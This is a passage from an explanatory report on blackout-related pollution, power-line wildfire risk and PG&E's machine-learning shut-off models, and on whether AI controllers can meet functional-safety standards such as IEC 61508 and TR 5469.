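The blackout of 14 August 2003 in North America caused some of the largest documented releases. It took 508 generating units at 265 power stations offline, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 3*. In New York, sewage began to spill within minutes. Elliott (2003), in *Sewage Spill Exposed a Lingering City Problem*, reported that the city had released 490 million US gallons (about 1.9 billion litres) by the time power returned, including 145 million from its largest pumping station. The same station had overflowed in the 1977 blackout, when the city spilled 828 million gallons. In 2003, backup diesel generators also failed at a treatment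 plant in Brooklyn, according to ENR's *When the NorthEast Power Grid Trips, Interlinked Networks Stumble As Well*.

| Place and year | Reported release | Litres |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | 828 million gallons of sewage | 3.1 billion |
| New York, 2003 | 490 million gallons of sewage | 1.9 billion |
| Cleveland area, 2003 | 57 million gallons, partly treated | 216 million |
| Michigan, 2003 | 57 million gallons of sewage | 216 million |

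The Cleveland figure comes from WWD's *Northeast Ohio Regional Sewer District to Conduct Power Failure Evaluation* and the Michigan figure from Hulett's *Blackout Leads to Sewage Overflows*. The identical numbers may be a coincidence, or one report may have taken its figure from the other. According to Hulett, Michigan released about 50 billion gallons of sewage in an ordinary year, mostly because of rain. The blackout added roughly 0.1% to that, although a concentrated spill can still close beaches and harm local wildlife.

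The sewage plant in Vigo, on Spain's Atlantic coast, stopped during the 2025 blackout and discharged into the sea. The local news site Metropolitano reported that the mayor confirmed the discharge and banned bathing. It also reported that three environmental groups blamed a lack of emergency power and said untreated sewage had flowed into the bay for at least ten hours. At 200 litres per person a day, the city's roughly 300,000 people would produce about 25 million litres of sewage in that time. The regional government advised people throughout Galicia not to swim in rivers or the sea for 24 hours.

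Refineries and chemical plants release pollution when they lose power. Their pumps and compressors stop, but hot liquids keep giving off gas, so the pressure rises. Operators send the gas to a flare, a tall burner that turns most of it into less dangerous substances. The power loss can also cut off the steam or air that helps the flare burn cleanly, so it produces black smoke.

During the blackout on 28 April 2025, all five of Repsol's Spanish refineries shut down. Smoke rose from the Bilbao refinery, and people saw flaring at the one in Tarragona, according to Argus' *Power outage hits Spanish refineries* (2025). Argus also reported that another company, Moeve, used backup generators to keep control of its plants. The Bilbao refinery lost power again in February 2026, and black smoke came from three flares, according to Orain's *All units at Petronor's Muskiz refinery have been stopped*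 (2026).

When a refinery in El Paso, Texas, lost power on 8 July 2025, it released 501 pounds (227 kg) of sulphur dioxide in five hours, according to the company's initial report to the state, cited in Gigafact's *Did a recent El Paso oil refinery flare violate Texas environmental regulations?* (2025). The release did not break any air pollution limit because of an exemption for emergencies.

Flaring usually means a plant's protection has worked. The danger is much greater when backup power fails too. In 2017, floodwater from Hurricane Harvey cut off the main and emergency power at Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. About 160 tonnes of organic peroxides that needed refrigeration warmed up, decomposed and burned. A grid failure caused by AI could cause the same loss of cooling, but whether anything escaped would depend on the plant's own emergency supply. Reliable backup generators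 at sewage pumps and chemical plants reduce pollution from blackouts, whatever their cause.

### Could AI prevent a cascade, or cause one?

AI can help most in the minutes and hours before a cascade. The 2003 North American blackout developed slowly at first. Alarm software in an Ohio control room failed, and for more than an hour operators did not realise that their grid was losing lines. The final cascade then spread in about seven minutes. The official US–Canadian investigation found that disconnecting some customers around Cleveland in time would probably have contained it. Software that detected from other data that the grid was weakening could have given staff the chance to do this.

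In Spain, a model might have learned to spot the combination of lightly loaded lines, disconnected reactors, and generators that did not respond to voltage. It could have advised staff to connect reactors during the ten quiet minutes. But it would have needed data that the operators lacked, and continental Europe had had no earlier blackout of this kind to train it on. A simulator could have supplied examples only if its designers had included the faulty relay settings.

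In the last seconds before a blackout, simpler automatic controls are probably better. A generator can raise or lower its reactive power in response to the voltage it measures, without waiting for a forecast or a message from the control room. Engineers can test this response in advance. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Joule* that simulated billions of possible triggering events on Europe's future grid. The study found that blackout risk could rise as emissions fall, but that spending an extra €1.1 to 2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission could reduce it. This would raise Europe's spending on its electricity system by about 2%.

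AI could also make large disturbances more likely if many companies relied on similar models. Suppose 20 companies each schedule their generation with a forecast whose typical error (standard deviation) is 100 megawatts. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the typical total error is:

100 × √20 ≈ 450 megawatts

If all 20 companies use the same model and weather data, their errors may be in the same direction and add up to 100 × 20 = 2,000 megawatts, about as much as Spain lost in its three large groups of disconnections. Each company would see only its own ordinary error of 100 megawatts, so testing companies individually would not reveal the danger.

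The Iberian blackout included a common-cause failure that did not involve AI. Many renewable plants followed the same fixed-power-factor rule, so when their output dropped, they all absorbed less reactive power at once. Batteries and power plants that use similar AI to respond to electricity prices could also change their output at the same moment. Having separate companies and control rooms does not help much if their software makes the same mistake.

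Using different models and weather forecasts would make the errors less alike, although models trained on the same history may still fail in the same situations. Limits on how fast each plant can change its output are more dependable, because they work even when every forecast is wrong. The panel recommended smoothing changes in output after finding that some generators had no limit. If each plant were limited to 10 megawatts a minute, 20 plants given the same bad instruction could change the supply by at most 200 megawatts in the first minute, leaving time for other controls to respond.

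## Power lines and wildfire: automatic reclosing and AI-assisted shut-offs

In Spain, relays disconnected equipment that the grid needed. With rural power lines in hot, windy weather, the greater danger is that a damaged line stays live or that a device switches it back on. Utilities can change the settings of those devices or shut lines off before the wind arrives. In California, trained models now help them decide when to do so.

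### How a damaged line starts a fire

When a live wire falls against a metal cable or the ground, current can jump the gap as an arc, a discharge hot enough to ignite grass. Wires that swing into each other also arc, and a very high current can melt fittings on a pole and scatter hot metal. Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Electricity-Caused Fire*, a chapter of the inquiry into Australia's 2009 fires, gives a simple rule for the energy:

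arc energy is proportional to current × time

According to the Commission, how long an arc lasts matters more than its current in starting a grass fire. The arc has to dry the grass before it can ignite it, so a very short arc may not start a fire. Reducing the current helps less than the rule suggests, because most protective devices react more slowly to a smaller current, which lets the arc last longer.

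A recloser is a circuit breaker that restores power automatically. When it detects a fault, it opens, waits briefly, and closes again. If the fault has gone, perhaps because a branch has blown clear, the power stays on. If not, the recloser opens again, and after a set number of attempts, commonly three, it stays open until someone resets it. In Victoria, 70 to 75% of faults in an ordinary year are transient, and reclosing after these faults spares customers a wait of one to three hours for a repair crew. When the fault is permanent, each attempt sends current through the arc again.

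### Kilmore East, 2009

On 7 February 2009, a single-wire power line serving 20 customers broke at Kilmore East, north of Melbourne, in temperatures above 40 °C and winds of up to 72 km an hour. *The Kilmore East Fire*, by the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission, traces the break to metal fatigue beside a badly seated fitting that an inspector had missed a year earlier. The live wire touched a cable supporting a pole, and the arc set fire to the vegetation below.

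The line's recloser, a mechanical device without AI, restored the power three times before it locked out. The arc burned for 3.6 seconds in total, at about 5,000 °C. With reclosing disabled, the arc would have lasted 0.2 seconds, and experts told the Commission that the fire would probably not have started. The fire killed 119 people, destroyed 1,242 homes and burned 125,383 hectares.

Most of the 3.6 seconds probably came from the later attempts. SP AusNet, which owned the line, usually set these reclosers to trip fast twice and then slowly twice. The slow trips allow time for a fuse near the fault to blow, so that only a few customers lose power. If the fast trips took 0.2 seconds each, the slow ones took about 1.6 seconds each.

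The recloser worked as designed, but its design suited ordinary days, when most faults are transient. On 7 February, only 32% of the faults on SP AusNet's larger three-phase lines were transient, so a reclosing attempt was likely to meet a permanent fault about two times in three, compared with less than one in three normally.

Victoria's two main rural electricity distributors, SP AusNet and Powercor, knew that reclosing could start fires and disabled it on some lines on dangerous days. SP AusNet did so only where the fault current could exceed 3,500 amperes and the substation lacked a device to limit it. Powercor relied on an old table of fault energies and fire risk, according to which faults on single-wire lines released too little energy to need the precaution. Powercor could no longer find the analysis behind the table. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission did not want to leave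 the choice to the companies alone, partly because they had a financial incentive to keep the power on.

The Commission recommended disabling reclosing on all single-wire lines for the six most dangerous weeks of each fire season. Changing the settings day by day would have required crews to visit more than 1,000 devices. On the larger lines, where staff could change most settings remotely, it recommended allowing only one reclosing attempt on days when the authorities ban all outdoor fires. That would at least halve the energy released by a permanent fault, and most transient faults would still clear. According to the World Energy Council (2019), Victoria has since installed reclosers that operators can restrict on such days, along with devices that limit fault current.

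Better settings help only if the device detects the fault. At Coleraine, on the same day, a loose wire touched a tree. Too little extra current flowed through the branches to blow the fuse, and the line started another major fire.

### PG&E's fast-trip settings and shut-offs

More than five million trees stand within reach of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) lines in high-risk districts of northern and central California, the region the company supplies. PG&E uses two measures against fires. Its fast-trip settings cut the power within a tenth of a second of something touching a live line. In a Public Safety Power Shutoff, PG&E turns the line off before anything has gone wrong.

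Fast-trip settings increase outages and reduce ignitions, according to PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024). One likely reason for the extra outages is that the breaker trips before a fuse can isolate a small section of the line. The breaker responds to a measured current, so tripping the line doesn't require a trained model.

The decision to shut off a line in advance depends much more on AI. PG&E's *Predicting Risk, Preventing Impact* (2026), a slide presentation by its meteorology team, describes three estimates that PG&E multiplies together:

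chance of a catastrophic fire = chance of an outage × chance that the outage ignites something × chance that the ignition becomes catastrophic

Each factor comes from a machine-learning model. The outage model was trained on about 650,000 outages since 2008, using wind, tree height, the age of poles and other data. The ignition model also uses how dry the vegetation is and whether fast-trip settings are on. The third model, the Fire Potential Index, was trained on satellite records of past fires and the weather at the time. PG&E calculates the result for every hour in each map cell of 0.7 square kilometres. Separately, the software company Technosylva runs about 100 million fire-spread simulations a day for PG&E.

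PG&E's internal procedure, the *Public Safety Power Shutoff Annex to the CERP*, describes how staff use these results to decide whether to shut off power. The thresholds below come from a newer document, PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026).

| Stage | What PG&E checks for local distribution lines |
|---|---|
| Minimum conditions, all required | Sustained wind above 31 km an hour, humidity below 30%, dry vegetation, Fire Potential Index above 0.20 |
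| Fire risk, either one sufficient | Combined fire score above 6, or simulated fires that spread faster than 0.6 km an hour with flames over 3 metres |
| Known defects | Unrepaired equipment or dangerous trees raise the fire score |
| Size | More than 140 map cells, about 98 square kilometres |
| Costs | Ratio of wildfire risk to outage risk, with a shut-off favoured above 1 |
| Decision | A meteorologist advises, and a senior officer decides |

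The models here only advise, and people are better placed to act as a real safeguard than in most of the cases so far. The officer has hours to decide, and the meteorologist can compare the models' output with weather station readings, federal forecasts and reports from staff in the field. But the procedure describes PG&E's models as the "main drivers" of the decision, so anyone who wants to overrule them needs strong evidence.

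The July 2026 shut-off tested the process in unfamiliar weather. PG&E's earlier shut-offs had involved dry winds blowing towards the sea. This time the wind blew inland, which normally brings moist air, but high pressure had suppressed the moist layer. The forecast crossed the thresholds too late for PG&E to send public agencies its earliest warnings, 48 to 72 hours ahead. Federal forecasters disagreed about how serious the danger was. One National Weather Service office issued a fire warning for part of the area, while two others mentioned elevated risk in their forecasts but issued no warning.

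On 15 July, PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties after judging that the alternatives, disabling reclosers and clearing more vegetation, would not reduce the wildfire risk enough. Once the wind dropped, crews inspected the lines and restored power in an average of 3.6 hours.

### How a small error changes the decision

Suppose a line has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a 5-billion-dollar fire during a windstorm. The expected loss is:

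5,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 million dollars

If a power line has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a wildfire that would cause 5 billion dollars in damage, the expected loss is 2.5 million dollars. A shut-off that would cost customers 1.5 million dollars is therefore justified, as it would be for any chance of fire above about 1 in 3,333. If the model estimates the chance at 1 in 4,000, half the true value, the expected loss appears to be 1.25 million dollars and the line stays live.

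| Case | True chance of the fire | Model's estimate | Decision | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Shut off | None |
| Missed shut-off | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Stay live | $1 million |
| Needless shut-off | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Shut off | $1 million |

Modest errors in several models can combine to halve the estimated probability. If each of PG&E's three factors were 20% too low, their product would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 of the true value.

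The two mistakes have the same expected cost here, but a needless shut-off disrupts customers every time, while a missed one leads to catastrophe only once in 2,000 times. The other 1,999 times, nothing happens and nobody learns that the decision was wrong. In 2019, PG&E cut power to about a million customers and was later fined more than 100 million dollars for the resulting chaos, according to Energy Central's *Rising Fire Risk Prompts Utilities to Deliberately Cut Power*. A company that responds mainly to complaints will tend to set its threshold for shutting off power too high.

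Shut-offs also harm some customers far more than others. In July 2026, the 5,186 customers who lost power included 151 in a programme for people with medical needs, such as reliance on powered equipment at home. The shut-off affected 129 critical facilities, and sixteen customers received no warning. Without power, a rural household may be unable to pump water or receive an evacuation alert, so a shut-off can increase the harm from a fire that starts some other way. The World Energy Council notes that the loss of power and telecommunications is thought to have hindered relief work after the 2009 fires in Victoria. PG&E says its measures to reduce the shut-off's impact kept about 22,800 other customers connected in July 2026. Its options include rerouting power and using temporary generators.

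PG&E tries to include these harms in its cost comparison. It uses past outages, including the 2003 blackout in New York, to estimate deaths from lost power, and it gives extra weight to vulnerable customers. For wildfires, it uses the largest number of people and buildings affected in Technosylva's simulations.

The main inputs PG&E lists for this tool do not include the chance of an ignition. If the tool leaves it out, the example's ratio would be 5 billion ÷ 1.5 million, or about 3,300, instead of 1.7. Almost any line near homes would then pass, so the fact that all 24 distribution circuits in the July 2026 plan passed would be weak evidence that the shut-off was worthwhile. The ratio can also be too low, because each simulation covers only eight hours of burning. PG&E therefore allows its meteorologist to recommend a shut-off even when the ratio is below 1.

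### What outside reviewers found

After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's energy safety regulator asked the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board whether utilities' models could handle such extremes. *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a draft by the board's staff, found serious weaknesses in the simulations of fire spread. Their equations come from laboratory fires in winds equivalent to about 48 km an hour outdoors, but gusts in Los Angeles reached 110 to 130 km an hour, and nearly 160 in places. The simulations also ignore embers, which the wind can carry far ahead of the flames.

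The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board staff recommend caution with absolute risk values, as opposed to rankings of the most dangerous lines. An error that affects every line equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but it distorts any comparison between a line's risk and the cost of an outage. PG&E has reported a "poor correlation" between simulated fires and the number of buildings that real fires destroyed. Utilities have nevertheless reported risk to as many as 15 decimal places.

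These criticisms concern planning models, which utilities use to choose where to bury or strengthen lines. The draft makes no recommendations on the operational models behind shut-offs. Staff reason that these models use current weather, and that how far a result exceeds a threshold may not affect the decision. That is more reassuring in an extreme storm, when every reasonable model would exceed the threshold, than in a marginal case like July 2026. The review also covered only the consequences of a fire, not its likelihood, so it did not assess the machine-learning models of outages and ignitions.

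Outsiders also struggle to reconstruct shut-off decisions. Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania write that these decisions often lack transparency and consistency. They trained a model on utilities' reports to work out which forecasts lead to a shut-off. Such a model can show whether a utility makes similar decisions in similar weather, but not whether those decisions were right.

### Validation after a shut-off

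If PG&E shuts off a line and no fire starts, the shut-off may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. The best available evidence comes from the crews who inspect the line before restoring power. After the 2019 shut-off, they found 550 cases of wind damage that could have started fires, according to Energy Central. After a shut-off in August 2021, PG&E (2021) reported at least ten cases of damage or hazards, at least four of which could have started a fire. In July 2026, crews found none.

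These counts cannot show whether a shut-off prevented a fire. A wire that broke while the power was off might not have started a fire with the power on, so someone has to estimate the chance that it would have. Technosylva did this for a shut-off in October 2019, but it also supplies the simulations used to justify shut-offs. Finding no damage does not prove that a shut-off was unnecessary, because a branch can brush a dead wire and blow away without leaving a trace, and a 1 in 2,000 risk will nearly always pass without incident.

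Shut-offs also distort the data that engineers use to train the next model. Suppose a region has 1,000 line-days of strong wind (one line for one day each), and ten ignitions would occur if every line stayed live. The utility correctly identifies the 800 most dangerous line-days and shuts off power for them, which prevents nine ignitions, and the tenth occurs on one of the other 200.

| How engineers treat the shut-off days | Ignitions in the data | Estimated rate |
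|---|---|---|
| True rate without shut-offs | 10 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Count them as days without an ignition | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Leave them out | 1 in 200 | 0.5% |

Counting the shut-off days as safe makes the wind look a tenth as dangerous as it is. Leaving them out still gives only half the true rate, because the remaining days were milder. The same error kept the line live in the earlier example. A model retrained this way could recommend fewer shut-offs because earlier ones had prevented fires.

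PG&E trained its outage model on data from every hour since 2008, giving more weight to recent years to reflect improvements to the grid. Those years also had the most shut-offs. The distortion would depend on how PG&E treats the hours when a line was off, which it does not explain in its presentation.

Fast-trip settings also alter the record. PG&E's planning models are meant to predict fires as if these settings were off, so its engineers remove the settings' estimated effect from the training data. The estimate comes from a trial on 160 circuits between July and October 2021. The correction is sensible, but it relies on one fire season and assumes those circuits resemble the rest. The operational ignition model instead takes the setting as an input. Its predictions can be wrong if staff turn the settings on mainly in dangerous weather, because the data then include few comparable days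 with the settings off.

The published accuracy scores do not resolve these problems. PG&E reports a score of 0.72 for its outage model, and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model rates a random case with an outage above a random case without one, so it measures only ranking. If the model halved every probability, it would get the same score but would leave the line in the example live. The scores also measure predictions of outages, which are common, rather than of catastrophic fires.

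PG&E runs its models on more than 30 years of past weather and checks which historical fires its thresholds would have caught. Most of those years came before the shut-offs, so they distort the record less. But the presentation names only eight fires, including the Camp Fire of 2018. Even if the thresholds caught all eight, they could still miss up to 31% of fires, at 95% confidence. That figure also assumes a fair test, but PG&E used past fires to set the thresholds.

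A utility could learn more from lines that come close to the shut-off threshold but stay live. If it stored each forecast before the storm and later compared it with the outages and ignitions on those lines, it could detect a model that consistently underestimates the risk. Ignitions are far more common than catastrophic fires, so the evidence would build up faster, but it would not cover the most dangerous days, when the lines are off.

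## Can a learned controller meet functional-safety standards?

PG&E sets its own thresholds for shutting off power, and outsiders have trouble checking them. Chemical plants that follow international safety standards must show that a safeguard is reliable enough before they count on it. A learned controller can run such a plant today if the safety calculation gives it almost no credit for reducing risk and a simpler system backs it up. A neural network used as the safeguard does not yet have a complete route to approval.

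### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic and programmable safety systems, including those in industries that have no standard of their own. IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. In both standards, harm includes damage to the environment.

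Meeting a functional-safety standard starts with defining a safety function, which is a stated action that prevents a specific hazardous event, such as "close the inlet valve when the tank is 95% full." "Run the column safely" doesn't qualify because nobody could test it.

The team then works out how reliable the function must be, for example with the layer of protection analysis that followed Buncefield, and assigns it a safety integrity level.

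| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures an hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The second column applies to functions that are needed at most once a year, such as a tank's overfill trip. The other two apply to functions that are needed more often or control something continuously. Railways use the same levels. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes level 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, and reports that railways do not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as spotting obstacles on the track.

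These rates describe random faults such as a relay wearing out well, but a design error has a definite cause and persists until someone changes the design or the procedure. One example is the Buncefield switch, which stopped working when its lever dropped. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for an undiscovered mistake, so IEC 61508 instead sets rules for how people work. It calls for written requirements, reviews, recommended programming techniques and tests that engineers can trace back to each requirement. These rules get stricter at higher levels.

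The safety system must also be independent enough that a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable it. Under IEC 61511, a company cannot claim that those controls fail less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the upper edge of level 1, unless it builds the controller to the safety standard. This is the limit of about 0.1 failures a year from the Buncefield section.

The last requirement is management of change. Before anyone modifies a safety system, the company has to assess what the change could affect and authorise it.

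### Which requirements a trained model strains

A trained model can meet some of these requirements as well as any other software. Once training has stopped, a neural network is a fixed calculation, and it runs on a computer with ordinary hardware failure rates. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of the next edition, which allows safety integrity levels for that hardware whatever kind of software it runs. Engineers can also review the program libraries that do the arithmetic.

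The difficulty lies in the parameters, the numbers that training produces. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Even if reviewers check every line of the code that trains a reservoir controller and find no errors, the controller could still keep the water dangerously high because its reward gave too little weight to floods, as in the Lake Como example. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse.

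Some learned controllers are transparent. If learning only tunes the three constants in the one-line rule from the first section, an engineer can read the tuned rule and analyse the loop on paper as before.

Even the first requirement, a stated function, can be hard to meet. AI is most attractive for tasks where nobody can write down the right rule, such as deciding how much water to release before a storm. A tester then has no correct answer to compare with the output. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that developers using AI cannot fully show compliance with conventional good practice and will have to fill the gap with other safety arguments.

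### How much a test record can prove

One such argument is a long record without failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

The first closed-loop run at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so the 3/n rule from the first section gives an upper bound of about 0.0036 dangerous failures an hour, or 31 a year. The controller is probably far better than that, but 840 hours is too short a run to show it. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ an hour, the upper edge of level 1, would take 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

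| Level | Continuous running without a dangerous failure | Or tests without a failure, if the function acts on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 years | 30 |
| 2 | 340 years | 300 |
| 3 | 3,400 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 34,000 years | 30,000 |

Four years of continuous running without a dangerous failure would give an upper bound of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, nearly nine times the limit for level 1. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the running time needed to demonstrate level 1 from 34 years to 54.

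Thirty-four plants could together collect the operating hours in one year, but only if they all ran the same controller under similar conditions. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili learned from simulators of different processes, so operating hours at one plant are weak evidence about the controller at the other.

Functions that act on demand can be much easier to test if testers can reproduce the demand. A technician can lift the float of an overfill switch 300 times in a day. But an AI that has to recognise dangerous floods would have to be tested on 300 different floods like those it will face, and no river has a gauge record with that many extreme ones.

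The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Suppose a gate controller works on every ordinary day but always fails in a flood expected once in 100 years. It averages 0.01 failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is comfortably within level 1. A 34-year test would have a 71% chance of including no such flood. For a dam, the chance of failure in each large flood is therefore a better measure than the hourly rate.

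The calculation also assumes that someone notices every dangerous failure. If an interlock blocks a bad command, nothing visible happens, and the record shows no failure unless staff log the event.

IEC 61508 accepts some evidence from operating experience, under the term "proven in use". IEC says the new edition revises the annex on this subject, adding explanations and examples. Ladkin describes statistical evaluation of safety-related software as controversial.

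### What simulation adds

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can cover 300,000 hours of operation in under two weeks. Aviation researchers have relied on simulation to test learned controllers. Ladkin describes how NASA flew an MD-11 airliner on engine thrust alone, using a neural network that translated the pilot's usual commands into thrust and kept adapting during flight. NASA later tested a similar idea on a modified F-15 fighter. In 2010, researchers described the usual check on such controllers as simulating a huge range of randomly chosen flight conditions. The real flights had human pilots and took place over a nearly empty desert.

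The resulting bound applies to the simulated plant. Suppose that in one hour out of 10,000, or about 53 minutes a year, the real plant is in a condition that the simulator leaves out, such as a sensor sliding up a wall. If the controller fails dangerously in a tenth of those hours, the rate is:

0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 an hour

These hours alone use up the whole allowance for level 1, however well the controller did in the simulator.

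Simulation is most useful for rare events that engineers know how to model. If a controller gets through 3,000 simulated 100-year floods without failing, its chance of failing in one is below about 1 in 1,000. Such floods happen about once a century, so the controller would fail in one less than once in 100,000 years on average. This holds only if the simulated rain, gauges and gates behave like the real ones.

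### How TR 5469 classifies AI

In January 2024, IEC and its sister organisation ISO published a technical report on these problems, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It notes that the mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

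The report classifies AI first by how a plant uses it. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions | A neural network that shuts down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that helps write the shutdown logic |
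| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A maintenance forecast on a separate computer |

The second classification concerns the technology. Engineers can develop and review class I AI with existing safety standards, but class II AI requires additional methods. No known set of methods reduces the risk of class III AI enough. Deep-learning models usually fall into class II or III.

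There is no accepted way for a class III model to meet functional-safety standards at levels A to C. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for a model of any class, even one that keeps learning while it runs, because the safety function is isolated from the model.

The boundary between levels C and D is therefore important. One example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that increases or decreases the number of demands on a safety system. The Yokkaichi controller moves valves on a column that has its own shutdown system, so level C seems right for it.

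Designers may prefer D, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) chose in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* for an AI that would help staff refuel ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a confidence range. A separate conventional system stops the refuelling when the gas reaches its flammable limit. On data from a test channel rather than a ship, the average forecast error was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01.

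The independent shutdown is a sound design, but level D is debatable. The AI is meant to change the demand on the safety system by helping operators act before the shutdown has to, and changing that demand is the report's example of level C. The AI can also use the same sensor readings as the shutdown system.

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 does not fit learned controllers. The report describes a model that answers questions, for example by making a prediction, whereas a controller sends commands that change the plant and so change its own next inputs. Ladkin quotes wording that differs from the published text, but the objection still has merit because, according to a note in the published report, its main diagram leaves out such feedback loops. TR 5469 also contains no requirements, though Ladkin points out that courts may still treat it as a guide to professional practice.

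### Standards in preparation

A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to set out the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements for three situations: AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions used to guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Part 3 will contain worked examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series together.

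The specification is still a draft. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its entry. In June, Reynolds & Moore (2026), a consultancy with a voting member in the working group, was still presenting the future direction of Part 1 as unsettled, and in October Flehmig and colleagues described the specification as under development.

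The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope covers class I software, and class II software in combination with TS 22440, but does not list class III software. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, its provisions for class II software will refer to an unfinished document.

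Several other changes are relevant to accidents described earlier in this report. According to IEC (2026), the hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures, and the software part adds requirements on repeating tests after a change.

TS 22440 may also influence AI that receives no safety credit. In the post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, argues that uses below level 1 also need managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. Most AI controllers in ordinary plant operation would fall below level 1.

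### Letting a simple system overrule the AI

While the standards remain incomplete, engineers can avoid most of the problem by giving the safety task to something simpler. A conventional system with its own sensor watches one measurement and overrules the AI at a fixed limit. The limit has to leave enough time to act:

trip level = full level − fastest filling rate × time to stop the flow

At Buncefield, the flow reached about 900 cubic metres an hour. If detecting the high level and closing the valves takes two minutes, the tank needs 30 cubic metres of free space above the trip level. The calculation assumes the worst possible command, so engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the AI.

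The same idea appears in the car industry, where safety levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing an AI that has a level D task with a simpler monitor, verified to level B for example, and a verified safe state. This reduces verification but does not remove the need for evidence about the AI. If the chance of failure for a hazard must be no more than 1 in 1,000 and the monitor achieves 1 in 100, engineers need either evidence that the AI supplies the remaining factor of ten or a better monitor.

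A poor AI controller can also weaken this protection by triggering the safety trip too often. If it pushes the plant to the trip limit several times a year, the trip no longer counts as a rarely used function, and engineers have to judge it by its failures per hour.

### Hazards with no quick safe state

Closing the valves makes a fuel tank safe, but a reservoir in a flood has no equivalent safe state, because the river keeps flowing whatever the controller does. Holding the gates in their last position, a common response to a faulty controller, could let the water overtop the dam. Suddenly opening them wide could drown people downstream, as happened at Cleveland Dam.

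The override therefore has to raise the release gradually, and it needs room in the reservoir while it does so:

room needed = (inflow − release)² ÷ (2 × permitted rate of increase)

In the earlier reservoir example, the release could rise by only 400 cubic metres a second each hour, so the reservoir needed 4.5 million cubic metres of free space to hold the excess water until the release matched an inflow of 1,500 cubic metres a second. If the inflow is 2,500, the initial gap between inflow and release is twice as large, and the space needed is four times as large, at 18 million cubic metres. The reservoir had only 20 million free at the start. A fixed water level chosen for the smaller flood would therefore trigger the override far too late in the larger one, while a level chosen for the larger flood would trigger it in many ordinary storms.

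A better override would also use how fast the water is rising. It could calculate the inflow from the level and the release, work out how much room the reservoir needs, and start opening the gates when only that much room remains, plus a margin in case the inflow is still growing. This is still simple enough to verify, but it needs a level gauge separate from the AI's.

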